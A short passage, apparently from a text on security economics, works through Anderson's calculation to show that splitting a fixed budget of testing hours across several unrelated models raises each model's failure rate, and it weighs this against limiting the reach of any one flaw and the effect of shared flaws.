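Variety has another cost when a whole industry adopts it, which follows from Anderson's calculation. Suppose testers have *H* hours in total. If everyone uses one model, its failure rate after testing is about *K*/*H*. If the industry uses *m* unrelated models and divides the hours equally, each model gets *H*/*m* hours and its failure rate is

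*K*/(*H*/*m*) = *mK*/*H*.

With four models, each fails four times as often, but any one flaw affects only a quarter of the users. That may be worthwhile for a government that fears a single attack on every hospital, but not for a spam filter. If the models share some flaws, dividing the testers does less harm, because a discovery in one model helps repair the others. But shared flaws also make an attack on one model more likely to work on the others, which the variety was meant to prevent.
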